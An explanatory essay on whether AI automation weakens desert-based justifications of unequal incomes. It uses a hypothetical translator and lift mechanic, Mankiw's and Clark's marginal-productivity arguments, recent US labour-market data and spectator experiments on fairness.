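# How AI could change beliefs about who deserves income

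## What it means to deserve an income

Market economies pay people very unequally. A common defence is that those who earn more have worked harder or contributed more. Philosophers call this an appeal to desert, meaning what a person ought to receive because of something they are or have done. This defence depends on differences in pay roughly matching differences in people's work. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that match harder to assume, because software can now write, translate, program and analyse at a level that until recently only trained people could reach. If AI takes over much more of that work, many incomes may depend less on people's work and more on what they own, or on whether a machine happens to do the same job.

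Suppose Vera translates equipment manuals and Joan repairs lifts in the same town. Both trained for four years, are good at their jobs, work forty hours a week and earn $70,000 a year. Then an AI system becomes able to translate a manual for a few dollars. Vera's clients leave, and within a year her income falls to $15,000. Joan still earns $70,000, because no machine can yet climb into a lift shaft and replace a worn cable. Vera is as skilled and hard-working as before. Did she deserve the $70,000, and does she deserve it now?

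### Desert, entitlement, need and incentive

People who think Vera has a complaint may have different complaints in mind. If the complaint is about desert, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* divides it into a deserver, the thing she deserves, and a desert base, which is the feature that makes her deserving. Here the deserver is Vera, the thing is an income, and the base might be her years of careful work. The least controversial rule about desert bases is that they must be facts about the deserver, so nobody deserves a prize for a race that someone else ran.

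Entitlement is a right to something under the rules or through fair exchange, whether or not the person deserves it. Vera is entitled to her fee for a manual she has delivered under contract, but not to next year's orders. A rich grandchild who treated his grandfather badly is entitled to the old man's fortune if the will names him, though he has done nothing to deserve it. Someone can also deserve a thing without being entitled to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes a racing driver who leads all the way and crashes on debris just before the finish. The driver arguably deserved to win, but the rules give the trophy to whoever crosses the line first.

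Some people defend unequal incomes on the basis of entitlement alone. The best-known version is the philosopher Robert Nozick's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes his theory that people are entitled to keep what they acquired justly or received by just transfer from someone entitled to it. The overall distribution doesn't have to fit any further pattern. On this view, there is no injustice because Joan's customers chose to pay her and Vera's chose to stop. Automation does little to weaken this defence, because the defence never depended on anyone's effort.

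Need is also distinct from desert. If Vera has a mortgage and a sick child, her need gives her a claim to help that would be just as strong if she had never translated a page. People often mix the two in ordinary talk. When an employee is productive, loyal and short of money because of illness in the family, colleagues may all agree that he deserves a raise but disagree about why. Theories of desert usually cover only working adults and leave basic needs to other principles, so someone can consistently hold that Vera no longer deserves $70,000 and that the public should still support her.

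Incentives are the easiest to confuse with desert, because the same payment can be both. A deserved payment is for work someone has done or is doing, while an incentive is meant to change what people will do. Building owners create an incentive, for example, when they raise mechanics' pay so that more people train as mechanics. By the same reasoning, Vera's pay should fall, because her old fee would draw newcomers into a trade with hardly any customers. That cut may make economic sense whether or not she deserved the loss.

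### Three bases that can disagree

Most contemporary philosophers who think people can deserve an income name one of three bases for it, all tied to socially productive work. The first is contribution, which means people should receive income according to the value of what they add to the social product. The second is effort, regardless of what the result is worth. The third is compensation, which ties people's income to the burdens of their work, such as danger or unpleasantness.

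Before the AI system arrived, Vera and Joan had roughly equal claims based on effort and contribution. But people who think pay should compensate for burdens already had reason to want Joan to earn more, because a mistake in a lift shaft can kill her, while Vera works at a desk. If Vera reacts to her loss by working sixty hours a week for the few clients who still want a human translator, she deserves more than Joan based on effort but less based on contribution, because her clients could get nearly the same text for almost nothing. Who deserves more as compensation depends on how many lost evenings equal one dangerous shift, and there is no agreed way to compare them.

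This conflict can arise without a machine. The philosopher Michael Boylan imagines two puzzle makers. One receives a puzzle that is already 80 percent complete and finishes it, while the other starts from nothing and completes 80 percent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the common reading credits the one who finished, though the other did four times as much of the puzzle.

Each base also has a weakness. The main moral objection to desert is that it makes income depend on things people do not control. This objection applies most strongly to contribution, since Vera had no say in which trade AI developers would automate first. She has more control over her effort, but effort is hard to measure, and most people who accept it as a base add that the goal must be worthwhile. Someone who spends sixty hours a week digging holes and refilling them deserves no wage for it. Once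 a machine translates manuals for a few dollars, it is an open question whether Vera's extra hours still count as worthwhile effort or are now more like digging holes and refilling them.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to justify incomes by desert at all. Napoletano (2024), in *Desert or dignity?*, argues that a wage is essentially the price an employer pays for labour. Customers who buy seeds at a garden shop do not normally say that they deserve the seeds, and Napoletano asks why workers should be different. A defender of desert has to show how employment differs from other exchanges. The obvious difference is that a job takes up a large part of a person's life, though it isn't clear that this is enough. T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion by another route, arguing that claims to deserve economic benefits either fail or are claims about some other kind of justice. If either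 philosopher is right, AI cannot destroy the desert-based justification of incomes, because that justification was never sound.

### Meritocracy and the economics of pay

Meritocracy is the view that jobs and incomes should go to people according to merit, or a society that works this way. For income, most defenders take merit to mean economic contribution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023). In the entry's example of a shared garden, if Lane contributes twice as much as Rory to the harvest, Lane should receive twice as much of it. Defenders usually also require equal opportunity, just as a fair race requires that no runner has a head start.

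Applying this idea outside a garden requires a measure of contribution. Economists often use marginal product, the extra output from adding one more unit of labour or capital while everything else stays the same. A gardener's marginal product is how much the harvest grows when that gardener joins and the land and tools don't change. In simple economic models a worker's pay equals their marginal product, and the argument that market pay rewards contribution starts from there. But marginal product depends on the other labour and capital available, so it can change even when the worker doesn't. Before the AI system, a translation agency that lost Vera would have finished far fewer manuals. Now it would finish only slightly fewer, because the software can fill the gap, so her marginal product has fallen sharply although she is as skilled as before.

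Some income lacks even this link to contribution. Economic rent is income above what was needed to produce a good, service or investment. The encyclopedia's example is a wild orchard whose owner charges people to pick the fruit, which would grow whether or not the owner was paid. Wages can also include rent. Suppose mechanics become scarce and Joan's pay rises to $100,000, though she would have kept repairing lifts for $70,000. The extra $30,000 is rent. Economists usually object to rent because it is wasteful. Meritocrats also consider it unjust, which is why a strict meritocracy might be much more equal than most present economies. Someone can therefore believe in desert without approving of the incomes people now have.

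The last of these terms, the labour share, is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. If workers receive 60 of every 100 dollars of national income, the labour share is 60 percent. When Vera's clients cancel her contract and buy a software subscription, what they still spend goes to the software company, which pays some of it to its own staff as wages and keeps some as profit for its owners. If the owners' part is large and the same thing happens in many trades, the labour share falls. A defence of incomes based on work then applies to less of national income. This does not prove that anyone has lost what they deserved, since owners may also have a desert claim if they saved and took risks.

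### Justification, belief and policy

Vera's loss raises three separate questions. The first is whether AI weakens the case that people deserve their incomes, which is a matter for argument that no survey can settle. The second is whether people change their minds about who deserves what when they see machines do the work. They might keep their beliefs even if the case for desert had failed completely, or change them for bad reasons while the case was still sound. The third is whether changed beliefs lead to different policies on taxes, transfers or ownership.

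Public debate often confuses whether we ought to live in a meritocracy with whether we do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meritocracy. The distinction matters for politics because many people who disagree about policy share the same ideal. The entry cites work by Suhay, Tenenbaum and Bartola, who found that Americans' perceptions of whether their economy is meritocratic correlate closely with their views on taxation and social welfare, even after controlling for party. Causation could run either way, since people who dislike taxes may come to see the economy as fair because that suits them.

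Beliefs about who deserves income also only partly determine which policies people support. Two voters may agree that Vera was simply unlucky, but one may want the government to send her a cheque while the other wants it to focus on creating jobs. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, wants governments to put full employment ahead of cash payments for people who lose work to AI, and to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services.

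### How far substitution has gone

Substitution means AI doing tasks in place of people rather than helping people do them. Mass substitution is still a forecast, and economists dispute the early signs. US unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0 percent. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month while employers cut 6,000 jobs. One economist Rainey quotes called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and another called it "shockingly weak".

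The evidence on people whom employers never hired is more suggestive. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, but higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom could also explain part of the gap.

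Employers increasingly blame AI for job cuts. They attributed 20,992 of the cuts they announced in November to it, and 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Even if all of those cuts had been white-collar jobs, they would amount to fewer than one in 200 of the roughly 32 million such jobs in the country. Total announced cuts in those eleven months were 41 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The AI figures also rely on the reasons companies give, and I expect some exaggeration because a firm that is reorganising around AI sounds better run than one with falling sales.

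Workers' accounts suggest a small effect so far. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a summer 2026 YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent credited it with a promotion or other advancement. But a question about lost jobs misses people who were never hired, and those are the people missing from the white-collar figures.

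It also cannot detect the loss of someone like Vera, who still has her trade but has lost most of her income from it. Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, looked for that kind of loss in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They used records of how people use the AI model Claude to sort 321 occupations by exposure to AI, then compared how wages and employment changed after 2023 in more and less exposed occupations. They found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations. The loss fell mainly on low earners, and top earners showed no significant effect. The comparison assumes that nothing else affected the same occupations at the same time, which is a strong assumption for the years after the pandemic.

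Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ far more than the data do. The consultancy McKinsey expects that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, though Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, estimate that about 11 million workers (between six and 16 million) may have to change occupation. The AI company Anthropic has published scenarios for the US job market, and Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reports that a fifth of white-collar jobs could be lost within four years.

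## Pay as a reward for contribution, and what automation does to that argument

Someone who thinks pay should reward contribution would say that Vera deserved her old income because her work added a lot to what her clients could produce. By the same standard, they would say she deserves the $15,000 she earns now that her work adds little. The best-known recent defence of this view is by the economist N. Gregory Mankiw, in *Spreading the Wealth Around* (2010). He calls it the Just Deserts Theory and offers it as an alternative to utilitarianism, the view that policy should maximise total well-being.

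### Mankiw's argument

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People should get what they deserve.
2. A person who contributes more to society deserves a higher income that reflects the greater contribution.
3. In a competitive market, every factor of production (labour, land or capital) earns the value of its marginal product.
4. The value of a person's marginal product is the value of what that person contributes.
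5. So in a competitive market, each person receives the income they deserve.

The first two premises are moral and the third is standard economics. The fourth connects them, and Mankiw does not defend it separately. He states that factors earn their marginal products and continues, "That is, each person's income reflects the value of what he contributed". Automation mainly challenges this step from what factors earn to what people contribute.

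Mankiw supports the moral premises by pointing to which incomes make people angry. Few people object to the millions that J. K. Rowling earned from Harry Potter or Steve Jobs from the iPod, but many object when a chief executive packs the board with cronies or a banker collects a bonus after a government bailout. He also argues that utilitarianism has consequences hardly anyone accepts. Tall people earn more on average, so a utilitarian government would tax height. Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl calculated that under such a tax, a tall man earning $50,000 would pay about $4,500 more than a short man on the same income. Most people laugh at this idea or recoil from it, which suggests that they care about more than total well-being. It doesn't show that they care about desert, because someone who believes only in entitlement would also reject the height tax.

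The conclusion applies to an idealised market, and Mankiw accepts several corrections for the real one. A factory owner who pollutes receives more than he contributes, so the government should tax the pollution. Scientists should get subsidies for basic research that benefits people who never pay for it. Most people want less poverty but would rather someone else paid to reduce it, so the government may tax everyone to relieve it. Vera could receive public support under this last rule because her neighbours care about her, not because she deserves it.

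Mankiw has a second argument for the same conclusion. If any group may leave and trade only among themselves, nobody has to accept less than they could get by leaving. The economists Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that, as the number of traders grows, the only distributions that no group would want to leave are those a competitive market would produce. But what a group could get by leaving depends on what it already owns. Translators who left with their skills but no land, machines or savings would probably be poor, so the right to leave protects owners much better than people who have only their labour.

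### Clark's law of wages

The economics behind the argument goes back to the American economist John Bates Clark. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), he set out to show that free competition tends to give workers what labour creates, owners of capital what capital creates, and entrepreneurs what their coordination creates. He was answering the charge that employers rob their workers, and wrote that if it were true, "every right-minded man should become a socialist".

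Clark called an economy honest if people get what they produce, and beneficent if what they produce is growing. After the AI system arrives, the market for translators is still honest, because Vera gets the full value of what her work adds, but it is not beneficent, because that value has shrunk. Clark thought a society's right to exist depended on its honesty, while beneficence bore only on whether it was wise to let the economy develop in its own way, so by his standards nobody has robbed Vera, even though she has lost a great deal.

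Clark's law describes the wages that would prevail if methods of production stopped improving. He claimed only that actual wages tend towards those rates at any moment, and he left the question of whether people ought to receive what they produce to "pure ethics". His contemporaries still read the book as a moral defence of existing incomes. Fiorito and Vatiero, in *On John Bates Clark's "Naive Productivity Ethics"*, found that economists of almost every school, including several of Clark's admirers, rejected that defence.

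### Wages in a formula

Economists now write Clark's idea with a production function, Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The marginal product of labour is ∂Y/∂L. The competitive wage equals this marginal product, multiplied by the price of the product if the wage is in money. An employer keeps hiring as long as another worker adds more than the wage. Each extra worker adds a little less than the one before, so hiring stops when the last worker adds an amount equal to the wage.

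The fact that wages tend to equal marginal products is little evidence that they are fair. In 1908, the economist Allyn Young considered what would happen if the law raised all wages by half. Unemployment would increase, but according to Fiorito and Vatiero, Young held that wages would still tend to equal marginal products. Employers would hire fewer workers, stopping at a higher marginal product than before. Since the equality holds at both wage levels, it cannot show which is fair.

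The most familiar production function is the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α). A is the general level of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly output (Y) responds to capital (K). The marginal product of labour (L) is (1−α)·Y/L. If the wage equals this marginal product, the total wage bill is (1−α)·Y, so labour's share of output is 1−α. Workers receive 60 percent of output when α is 0.4, and their share falls to 30 percent if automation raises α to 0.7.

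In a hypothetical town, 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. If capital's share of output, α, is 0.4, each worker earns $60,000 and the owners of capital receive $4 million. If α rises to 0.7 and output stays the same, each worker earns $30,000 and the owners receive $7 million. If the new technology also doubles output, the wage returns to $60,000 and the owners receive $14 million. Wages therefore need not fall when labour's share does. The workers' effort is the same in all three cases, yet on Clark's accounting labour's contribution falls from 60 to 30 percent of output when α rises.

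In a Cobb-Douglas economy, adding more machines of the old kind makes workers more productive, so wages rise and the labour share stays the same. The share falls only when the technology changes and α, the exponent on capital, rises. Workers are worse off if a machine can do their whole job.

### A machine that does the same job

Suppose a transcriber types ten pages of recorded interviews an hour, and software can produce pages of the same quality. The two are perfect substitutes, meaning that an employer does not care which one produced a page. If the software costs $5 a page, the employer will pay the transcriber at most $50 an hour, the software's price for ten pages. If that price falls to $0.50 a page, the highest wage the employer will pay falls to $5 an hour. The transcriber still types ten pages an hour with the same care, but she would have to type a hundred for her work to be worth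 $50 an hour to the employer again.

If people deserve pay for their effort, she deserves as much as she did before, yet she receives at most a tenth of what she could have earned. Her claim is even stronger for the years she spent learning the trade, when the work was clearly worth doing. Someone who holds this view may accept that her employer cannot keep paying $50, but will not say that she deserves $5.

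Whether her contribution has changed depends on what the word means. She types as many pages as before, and they are just as useful to readers. But the difference her presence makes has fallen by 90 percent, because an employer who loses her for an hour can now replace her work for $5. Mankiw's argument depends on this last meaning, since it is the only one of the three that a competitive wage tracks.

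Economists argued about this meaning long before AI. In an exchange that Fiorito and Vatiero describe, Herbert Davenport objected to Clark that workers and equipment produce things together, so when a worker leaves, part of the firm's loss comes from the lower efficiency of everything that remains. Clark's son, John Maurice Clark, replied that the loss is surely due to the person who is absent, not to those who are present. His reply is convincing when the worker is hard to replace, but less so when a substitute is available. If two firefighters reach a burning house and either could rescue the child alone, the one who carries her out makes no difference by this test. Most people would still say that this firefighter saved the child.

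A defender of Mankiw could answer that credit and pay are different, and that we can honour the firefighter without paying as if nobody else could have done the job. That seems right, but it means that pay does not follow contribution in the ordinary sense, which is the sense that makes the second premise attractive. Automation makes Mankiw's idea of contribution much harder to accept as a basis for desert, though it does not refute his argument, since every premise about the market can remain true while the transcriber's wage falls to $5.

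### What a machine's owner contributes

The money that employers save on transcribers goes partly to customers as lower prices and perhaps partly to the software's owners. Clark's work bears on whether the owners deserve their share because the software produced so much. He distinguished functional distribution, which divides income into wages, interest and profits, from personal distribution, which is how much each individual gets. He also wrote that only sentient beings have claims, so a machine deserves nothing for what it produces. But he held that when someone who provides capital receives what "his capital produces", he receives what he himself produces.

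Thomas Nixon Carver, who had studied under Clark, objected to this step in 1901. According to Fiorito and Vatiero, he pointed out that a socialist could agree that capital creates part of the product and that somebody should receive that part, but still want the state to own the capital. Suppose a woman leaves her transcription servers to a nephew who has never seen them. The servers produce as many pages for him as they did for her, so their productivity alone cannot show what either of them deserves.

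Owners can defend their income with better reasons than the machine's productivity. Somebody had to save before anyone could build the servers. Carver himself accepted that this matters, arguing that land would exist without landlords but capital would not exist without capitalists, so the service of capital is in a sense theirs. The aunt can make this argument about her servers, but the nephew can say only that he has not sold them and spent the money, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a rich man than for a poor one.

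The aunt also took a risk, since a rival product might have made her servers worthless. She chose the investment too, and if she saw earlier than others that people would want cheap transcripts, she used her judgement to help them in a way that looks a lot like work. These are real contributions, but they do not always match what owners receive. Suppose two nurses each save $10,000 from their wages. One buys shares in a company that makes transcription software, and the other buys shares in an agency that employs transcribers. The first nurse's money triples and the second loses everything. They saved the same amount and took similar risks, so only judgement could explain why one deserves $30,000 and the other nothing. If the first nurse picked the company because she liked its name, judgement does not explain it either. Nor can it explain why a worker deserves the gains from a pension fund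 that buys shares in every large company on the stock market, since the worker did not pick any of them.

In the town, the owners' income rose from $4 million to $7 million although they had saved no more than before. As with the transcriber, new technology changed the reward for the same behaviour, but the owners gained where the transcriber lost. Owners can reply that they invested because they hoped for such gains, but this is an argument about incentives rather than desert. If they would have invested for less, the excess is economic rent, and whether anyone deserves rent is a separate dispute.

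Mankiw could largely avoid this problem in 2010 because the very rich were earning more of their money from work than they had in the past. Among the top 0.01 percent of Americans, the share of income from capital fell from 71 percent in 1929 to 33 percent in 2007. Mankiw concluded that the "working rich" had replaced the leisure class. AI could reverse that change by raising capital's share, which would make Rowling a poor example of how people get rich.

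### Luck, prices and bargaining power

Mankiw returned to the theme in *Defending the One Percent* (2013), and Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for work on economic growth, wrote a sharp reply. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *Jousting over the One Percent* (2014), Solow argued that people do not deserve the part of their income that comes from their parents' wealth, connections or DNA. In his view, being born clever or beautiful can raise the market value of a person's marginal product without making them deserve more. He also denied that the typical rich person resembles Steve Jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *Who are the 1 percent?* (2014) reports his view that rents captured by the financial industry matter more.

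Mankiw answered that the usual economics of redistribution leaves out desert, and that he would be satisfied if economists paid more attention to it. He agreed that it is hard to work out what people deserve. His reply does not address the point about luck.

The younger Clark had offered a better reply decades earlier. He conceded that marginal productivity cannot settle whether unequal talent or inherited wealth is just. But Fiorito and Vatiero record that he thought a person who does twice as much useful work as someone of equal ability has a claim to twice the reward. After automation, this principle still applies to two equally able translators, but not to Vera and Joan, who have different abilities and whose incomes diverged because of what engineers could build.

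The philosopher Peter Baumann (2014) argues in *Defending the One Percent?* that Mankiw leaves three problems unsolved. He asks us to imagine executives who launch a product that creates jobs but damages the environment. To say what they deserve, we need a standard for weighing the jobs against the damage (the Criteria Problem), a way to measure how significant the contribution was (the Measurement Problem), and a rule for turning significance into money (the Problem of the Missing Desert Function).

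Baumann anticipates the natural reply that prices solve all three problems. On this view, a contribution is worth the dollars people will pay for it, and the deserved income is that same amount, less a tax for the environmental damage. He doubts that anyone can measure moral significance in money. Registered nurses in the United States earned $66,530 on average in 2009, while the average income in the top one percent was $1,219,700. He does not believe that a nurse's work has only about a twentieth of the significance of a top earner's. Davenport gave an even blunter example: an employer will pay for advertising lies if they bring in enough money.

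The transcriber's case supports Baumann. Anyone who measures contributions by price must conclude that a typed page became 90 percent less significant when software became cheap, although readers learn just as much from it. Prices reflect what one more page is worth to buyers, given how easily they can get others. Price is therefore a sensible basis for deciding whether to produce another page, but a much less obvious basis for deciding what someone deserves for having typed one.

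Nancy Folbre, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, rejects the economic premise that pay matches contribution. In *Just deserts?* (2016), she argues that differences in bargaining power based on citizenship, class, race and gender significantly and unfairly affect pay. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Are Our Earnings Really Our 'Just Deserts'?* summarises her reasons for expecting a large gap between contributions and wages, including uncompetitive markets and the manipulation of markets by powerful groups.

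Mankiw can reply that his conclusion was always about competitive markets, so unfair bargaining power is a reason to repair the market rather than to abandon the idea that people can deserve their pay. He also thinks the very rich have mostly earned their incomes. In the 2013 article, he argues that companies with a few controlling owners also pay their chief executives highly, even though those owners have a strong incentive not to overpay. Limiting the theory to competitive markets protects it from the bargaining power objection, but the more often markets fall short of competition, the fewer actual incomes it can justify.

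By Mankiw's standard, automation can end a worker's underpayment without raising her pay. Suppose the transcriber's employer was the only one in town and paid her $30 an hour when her work was worth $50. She then deserved $20 an hour more. If the cost of the software falls from $5 to $3 a page, her work is worth only $30 an hour, and her unchanged pay is exactly what she deserves by that standard.

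### Undeserved talent

The philosopher John Rawls took the point about luck further than Solow did. In Baumann's version of Rawls's argument, a person deserves a reward for an achievement only if she also deserves the abilities and resources that made it possible. People typically do not deserve those, so they do not deserve the reward. They might still be entitled to it, however, so it does not follow that anyone may take it away from them.

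The first premise implies that no runner deserves a medal, because nobody deserves the lungs they were born with. Nozick objected on these lines in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that a person can deserve something without deserving everything that made it possible. It is harder to dismiss a weaker version of Rawls's argument, in which the more someone's success depends on luck, the weaker their claim to deserve its rewards.

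Thomas Mulligan accepts this weaker version and denies that it threatens meritocracy. In *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, Mulligan (2018) defends a society that first gives every child roughly equal education and health care and then distributes jobs and incomes by merit. Equal opportunity would remove most of the luck of upbringing. To deny that talent is luck, he relies on the philosopher Saul Kripke's thesis that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg. If Vera's gift for languages comes from her genes, she could not have existed without them. Luck requires that things could have gone otherwise, so she was not lucky to have the gift.

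Napoletano (2023), in *Can Essentiality of Origin Save Meritocracy From The Luck Objection?*, grants most of this but argues that the conclusion does not follow. Talents earn money only if other people want what they produce. After the television series *The Queen's Gambit* set off a boom in chess, strong players began to earn far more from streaming their games. Their audience was a matter of luck, even if they had their talent necessarily. Equal opportunity cannot remove this luck, because it gives the same chances only to people with the same talent.

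This criticism applies well to automation. Vera could easily have finished her career before a machine matched her gift for languages, even if she could not have existed without that gift. In Mulligan's meritocracy, everyone with her talent and diligence would have an equal chance of earning $15,000.

Mulligan's theory partly protects people against bad luck, because it bases desert on how excellent their economic actions are and not simply on how they turn out. A wise investment that fails through a freak event still counts in the investor's favour. By Napoletano's argument, Vera's careful translations would not count in the same way. A struggling artist can be as skilled and diligent as a successful programmer, but both know that the programmer's work meets a greater demand, so it is the more meritorious contribution. After a year without clients, Vera also knows that demand for her translations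 has fallen.

Napoletano's second criticism is about responsibility. We think that someone who commits a crime during a hallucination deserves a lighter punishment because they are less responsible for it. Nobody is responsible for their innate talents either, whether or not they have them by luck. Mulligan says it makes no sense to ask whether people deserve traits that make them who they are. But the claim that we are not responsible for our talents is easy to understand and seems true. We can understand a claim even if it describes something impossible, which is how we know that "Water consists of copper" is false.

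One response is to deny that luck matters. The philosopher David Miller argues that the best candidate deserves the job even if luck made her the best. Mulligan cannot say this, because he agrees that luck weakens desert. Others can, and they may say that Joan deserves her $70,000 however lucky it is that machines cannot yet climb into lift shafts. But on that view she would stop deserving it once machines could, so whether she deserves it seems to have little to do with Joan herself.

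### Defences that do not rest on desert

Some defenders of market incomes would be untroubled by automation. Mankiw counts Nozick as an ally, but Baumann points out that Nozick was an entitlement theorist, not a desert theorist. Nozick's defence never depended on anyone's effort or contribution, so replacing workers with machines doesn't weaken it, whether labour's share of income is 60 percent or 3 percent.

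Still, substitution changes which facts an entitlement theorist has to check. When most income comes from wages, the main question is whether workers and employers bargained freely, but as more income comes from capital, it matters more how the owners or their predecessors acquired that capital. Baumann notes that many holdings have force or fraud somewhere in their history. On Nozick's own terms, such holdings would do less to justify the income they produce.

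The economist Friedrich Hayek denied that market incomes follow merit. He defended prices as signals that let people respond to shortages and new inventions they know nothing about. Someone choosing between translation and lift repair need only compare the pay, without studying AI. Hayek accepted that hard-working people would sometimes lose through no fault of their own, because a system that paid for merit could not direct people to where others need them. The economist Frank Knight similarly thought marginal productivity explained how competition moves resources to their most valuable uses, and Fiorito and Vatiero show that he rejected any moral reading of it.

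This defence holds only in part once machines can replace workers. A fall in translators' pay is useful information for a student choosing a trade, but less useful to Vera if she is 58 and would need four years to qualify as a mechanic. If machines became cheaper than people in every trade she could enter, lower wages would give her a reason to leave translation but no other trade to move into. Prices would still help investors decide which machines to build, but they would give workers less of the guidance Hayek valued them for.

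The incentive argument for letting people keep their income also survives automation, but it favors different people. Suppose a tax leads the transcriber to work one hour less and type ten fewer pages. When the software costs $5 a page, replacing those pages takes $50 worth of resources, but at $0.50 a page it takes $5. Governments then have less reason to worry that taxing her will reduce output. They have more reason to worry about discouraging people whom machines cannot replace, such as Joan, and people who might pay for better machines. But the incentive argument justifies only as much income as it takes to get the work or investment. If investors would have built the software for half the profit, the argument gives no reason to let them keep the other half, although a government setting a tax in advance would rarely know that half was enough.

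## Which unequal incomes people accept as fair

People may oppose higher taxes on the rich because they think that the rich worked for their money, that the government would waste the revenue, or that high taxes slow growth. Answers to a survey question about these taxes therefore mix beliefs about who deserves income with beliefs about government and the economy. Economists separate these reasons with spectator experiments, in which an uninvolved person learns how money came to be divided between two others and then decides how to divide it.

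### Two workers and an outsider

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, ran one such experiment in the United States and Norway. They hired 1,334 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave each worker three assignments. For each assignment, they paired the workers at random and provisionally gave one worker in each pair $6 and the other nothing. They told the workers how the recipient was chosen, but not who it was, and that a third person might change the division.

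That third person, the spectator, was one of 1,000 the researchers recruited in each country. Each spectator saw a real pair of workers and could leave the $6 where it was or move some of it to the other worker. The workers received whatever the spectator decided. The spectator had nothing to gain either way, so the choice should show what he or she thought was fair.

The researchers randomly divided the spectators into three groups. In the first, chance had decided which worker got the $6. In the second, the money had gone to the more productive worker. In the third, chance had again decided, but moving money from one worker to the other came at a cost. Spectators in both countries accepted much more inequality when it was based on productivity than when it was based on chance. The cost of moving money hardly affected their choices. This suggests that talking about incentives will do little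 to persuade the public to accept high incomes, although a cost to two strangers in an experiment is much easier to ignore than a cost to the whole economy.

Americans also accepted more inequality than Norwegians did. The average Gini coefficient, which in this experiment runs from 0 for an even split to 1 if one worker gets everything, was 0.43 in the United States and 0.24 in Norway. If all the spectators in a country had chosen the same division, the two workers would have received about $4.29 and $1.71 in the United States, and $3.72 and $2.28 in Norway. Both groups faced identical situations, so different beliefs about how people get rich cannot explain the gap.

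### Egalitarians, libertarians and meritocrats

Researchers usually sort spectators into three types. Egalitarians want an equal split whether luck or performance caused the inequality, and libertarians accept the inequality in both cases. Meritocrats accept it if it comes from performance but not if it comes from luck. The labels describe how people divide money, not how they vote. Only the meritocratic view depends on what people deserve, while the libertarian view is closer to the idea that people are entitled to what they receive.

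Almås and colleagues estimated that meritocrats were the most common type in both the United States and Norway, at 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians. The national difference came from the other two types, with more libertarians in the United States and more egalitarians in Norway.

Freyer and Guenther (2025), in *Passive inequality and the dilemma of meritocracy*, classified 76 percent of American spectators as meritocrats, 21 percent as libertarians and 3 percent as egalitarians. On average, spectators removed about 80 percent of the inequality when chance had divided $10 between two workers, but only about 5 percent when the division followed the number of tasks each worker had chosen to complete.

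The task probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Freyer and Guenther's workers dragged sliders to the middle of a screen, which takes time and patience but no talent, so spectators had little reason to attribute a low score to genetic bad luck. Their study also defined meritocrats broadly, as anyone who removed at least half of the inequality due to luck and less than half of the inequality due to effort. Only 63 percent of spectators fitted one of the three types exactly.

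If AI made top incomes depend more on chance, only meritocrats would have a reason to change their minds, so their number limits how far opinion could shift in this way. Libertarians would still accept those incomes, and egalitarians would still object to them. Nobody in these experiments owned an AI system or lost work to one, so this and any other prediction about AI is an inference. Experiments in which automation itself causes the inequality test such predictions more directly.

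### When choice and chance mix

Most real incomes depend partly on people's choices and partly on things they don't choose. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) recreated this mixture in an experiment with 96 business students in Norway. Each student received 300 kroner, about $50, and chose how much of it to invest. A randomly assigned rate of return either doubled or quadrupled the investment.

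The researchers paired students and asked each one to divide the money the two had produced together. The students could keep money for themselves, so this was a dictator game rather than a spectator experiment.

If one student invests 100 kroner at the high rate and the other invests 200 at the low rate, each produces 400. A strict egalitarian splits the 800 evenly. A libertarian does the same, because each student gets what he or she produced. But a liberal egalitarian, who holds people responsible only for their choices, divides the money in proportion to what each student invested, so the one who invested 100 gets about 267 kroner and the one who invested 200 gets about 533.

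The researchers had to separate these views from plain selfishness. They assumed that each student keeps the amount y that maximises

V = γy − β(y − m)² / 2X

where X is the total, m is the amount the student considers fair for herself, and γ and β measure how much she cares about money and about fairness. The best choice is y = m + γX/β, as long as that is less than the total. A student who cares a lot about fairness keeps little more than m, while one with a β of zero keeps everything. Comparing choices across pairs with different investments and rates let the researchers estimate how common each idea of a fair share was. They put strict egalitarians at 43.5 percent, liberal egalitarians at 38.1 percent and libertarians at 18.4 percent. With so few students, the estimates can't show which of the first two groups was really larger.

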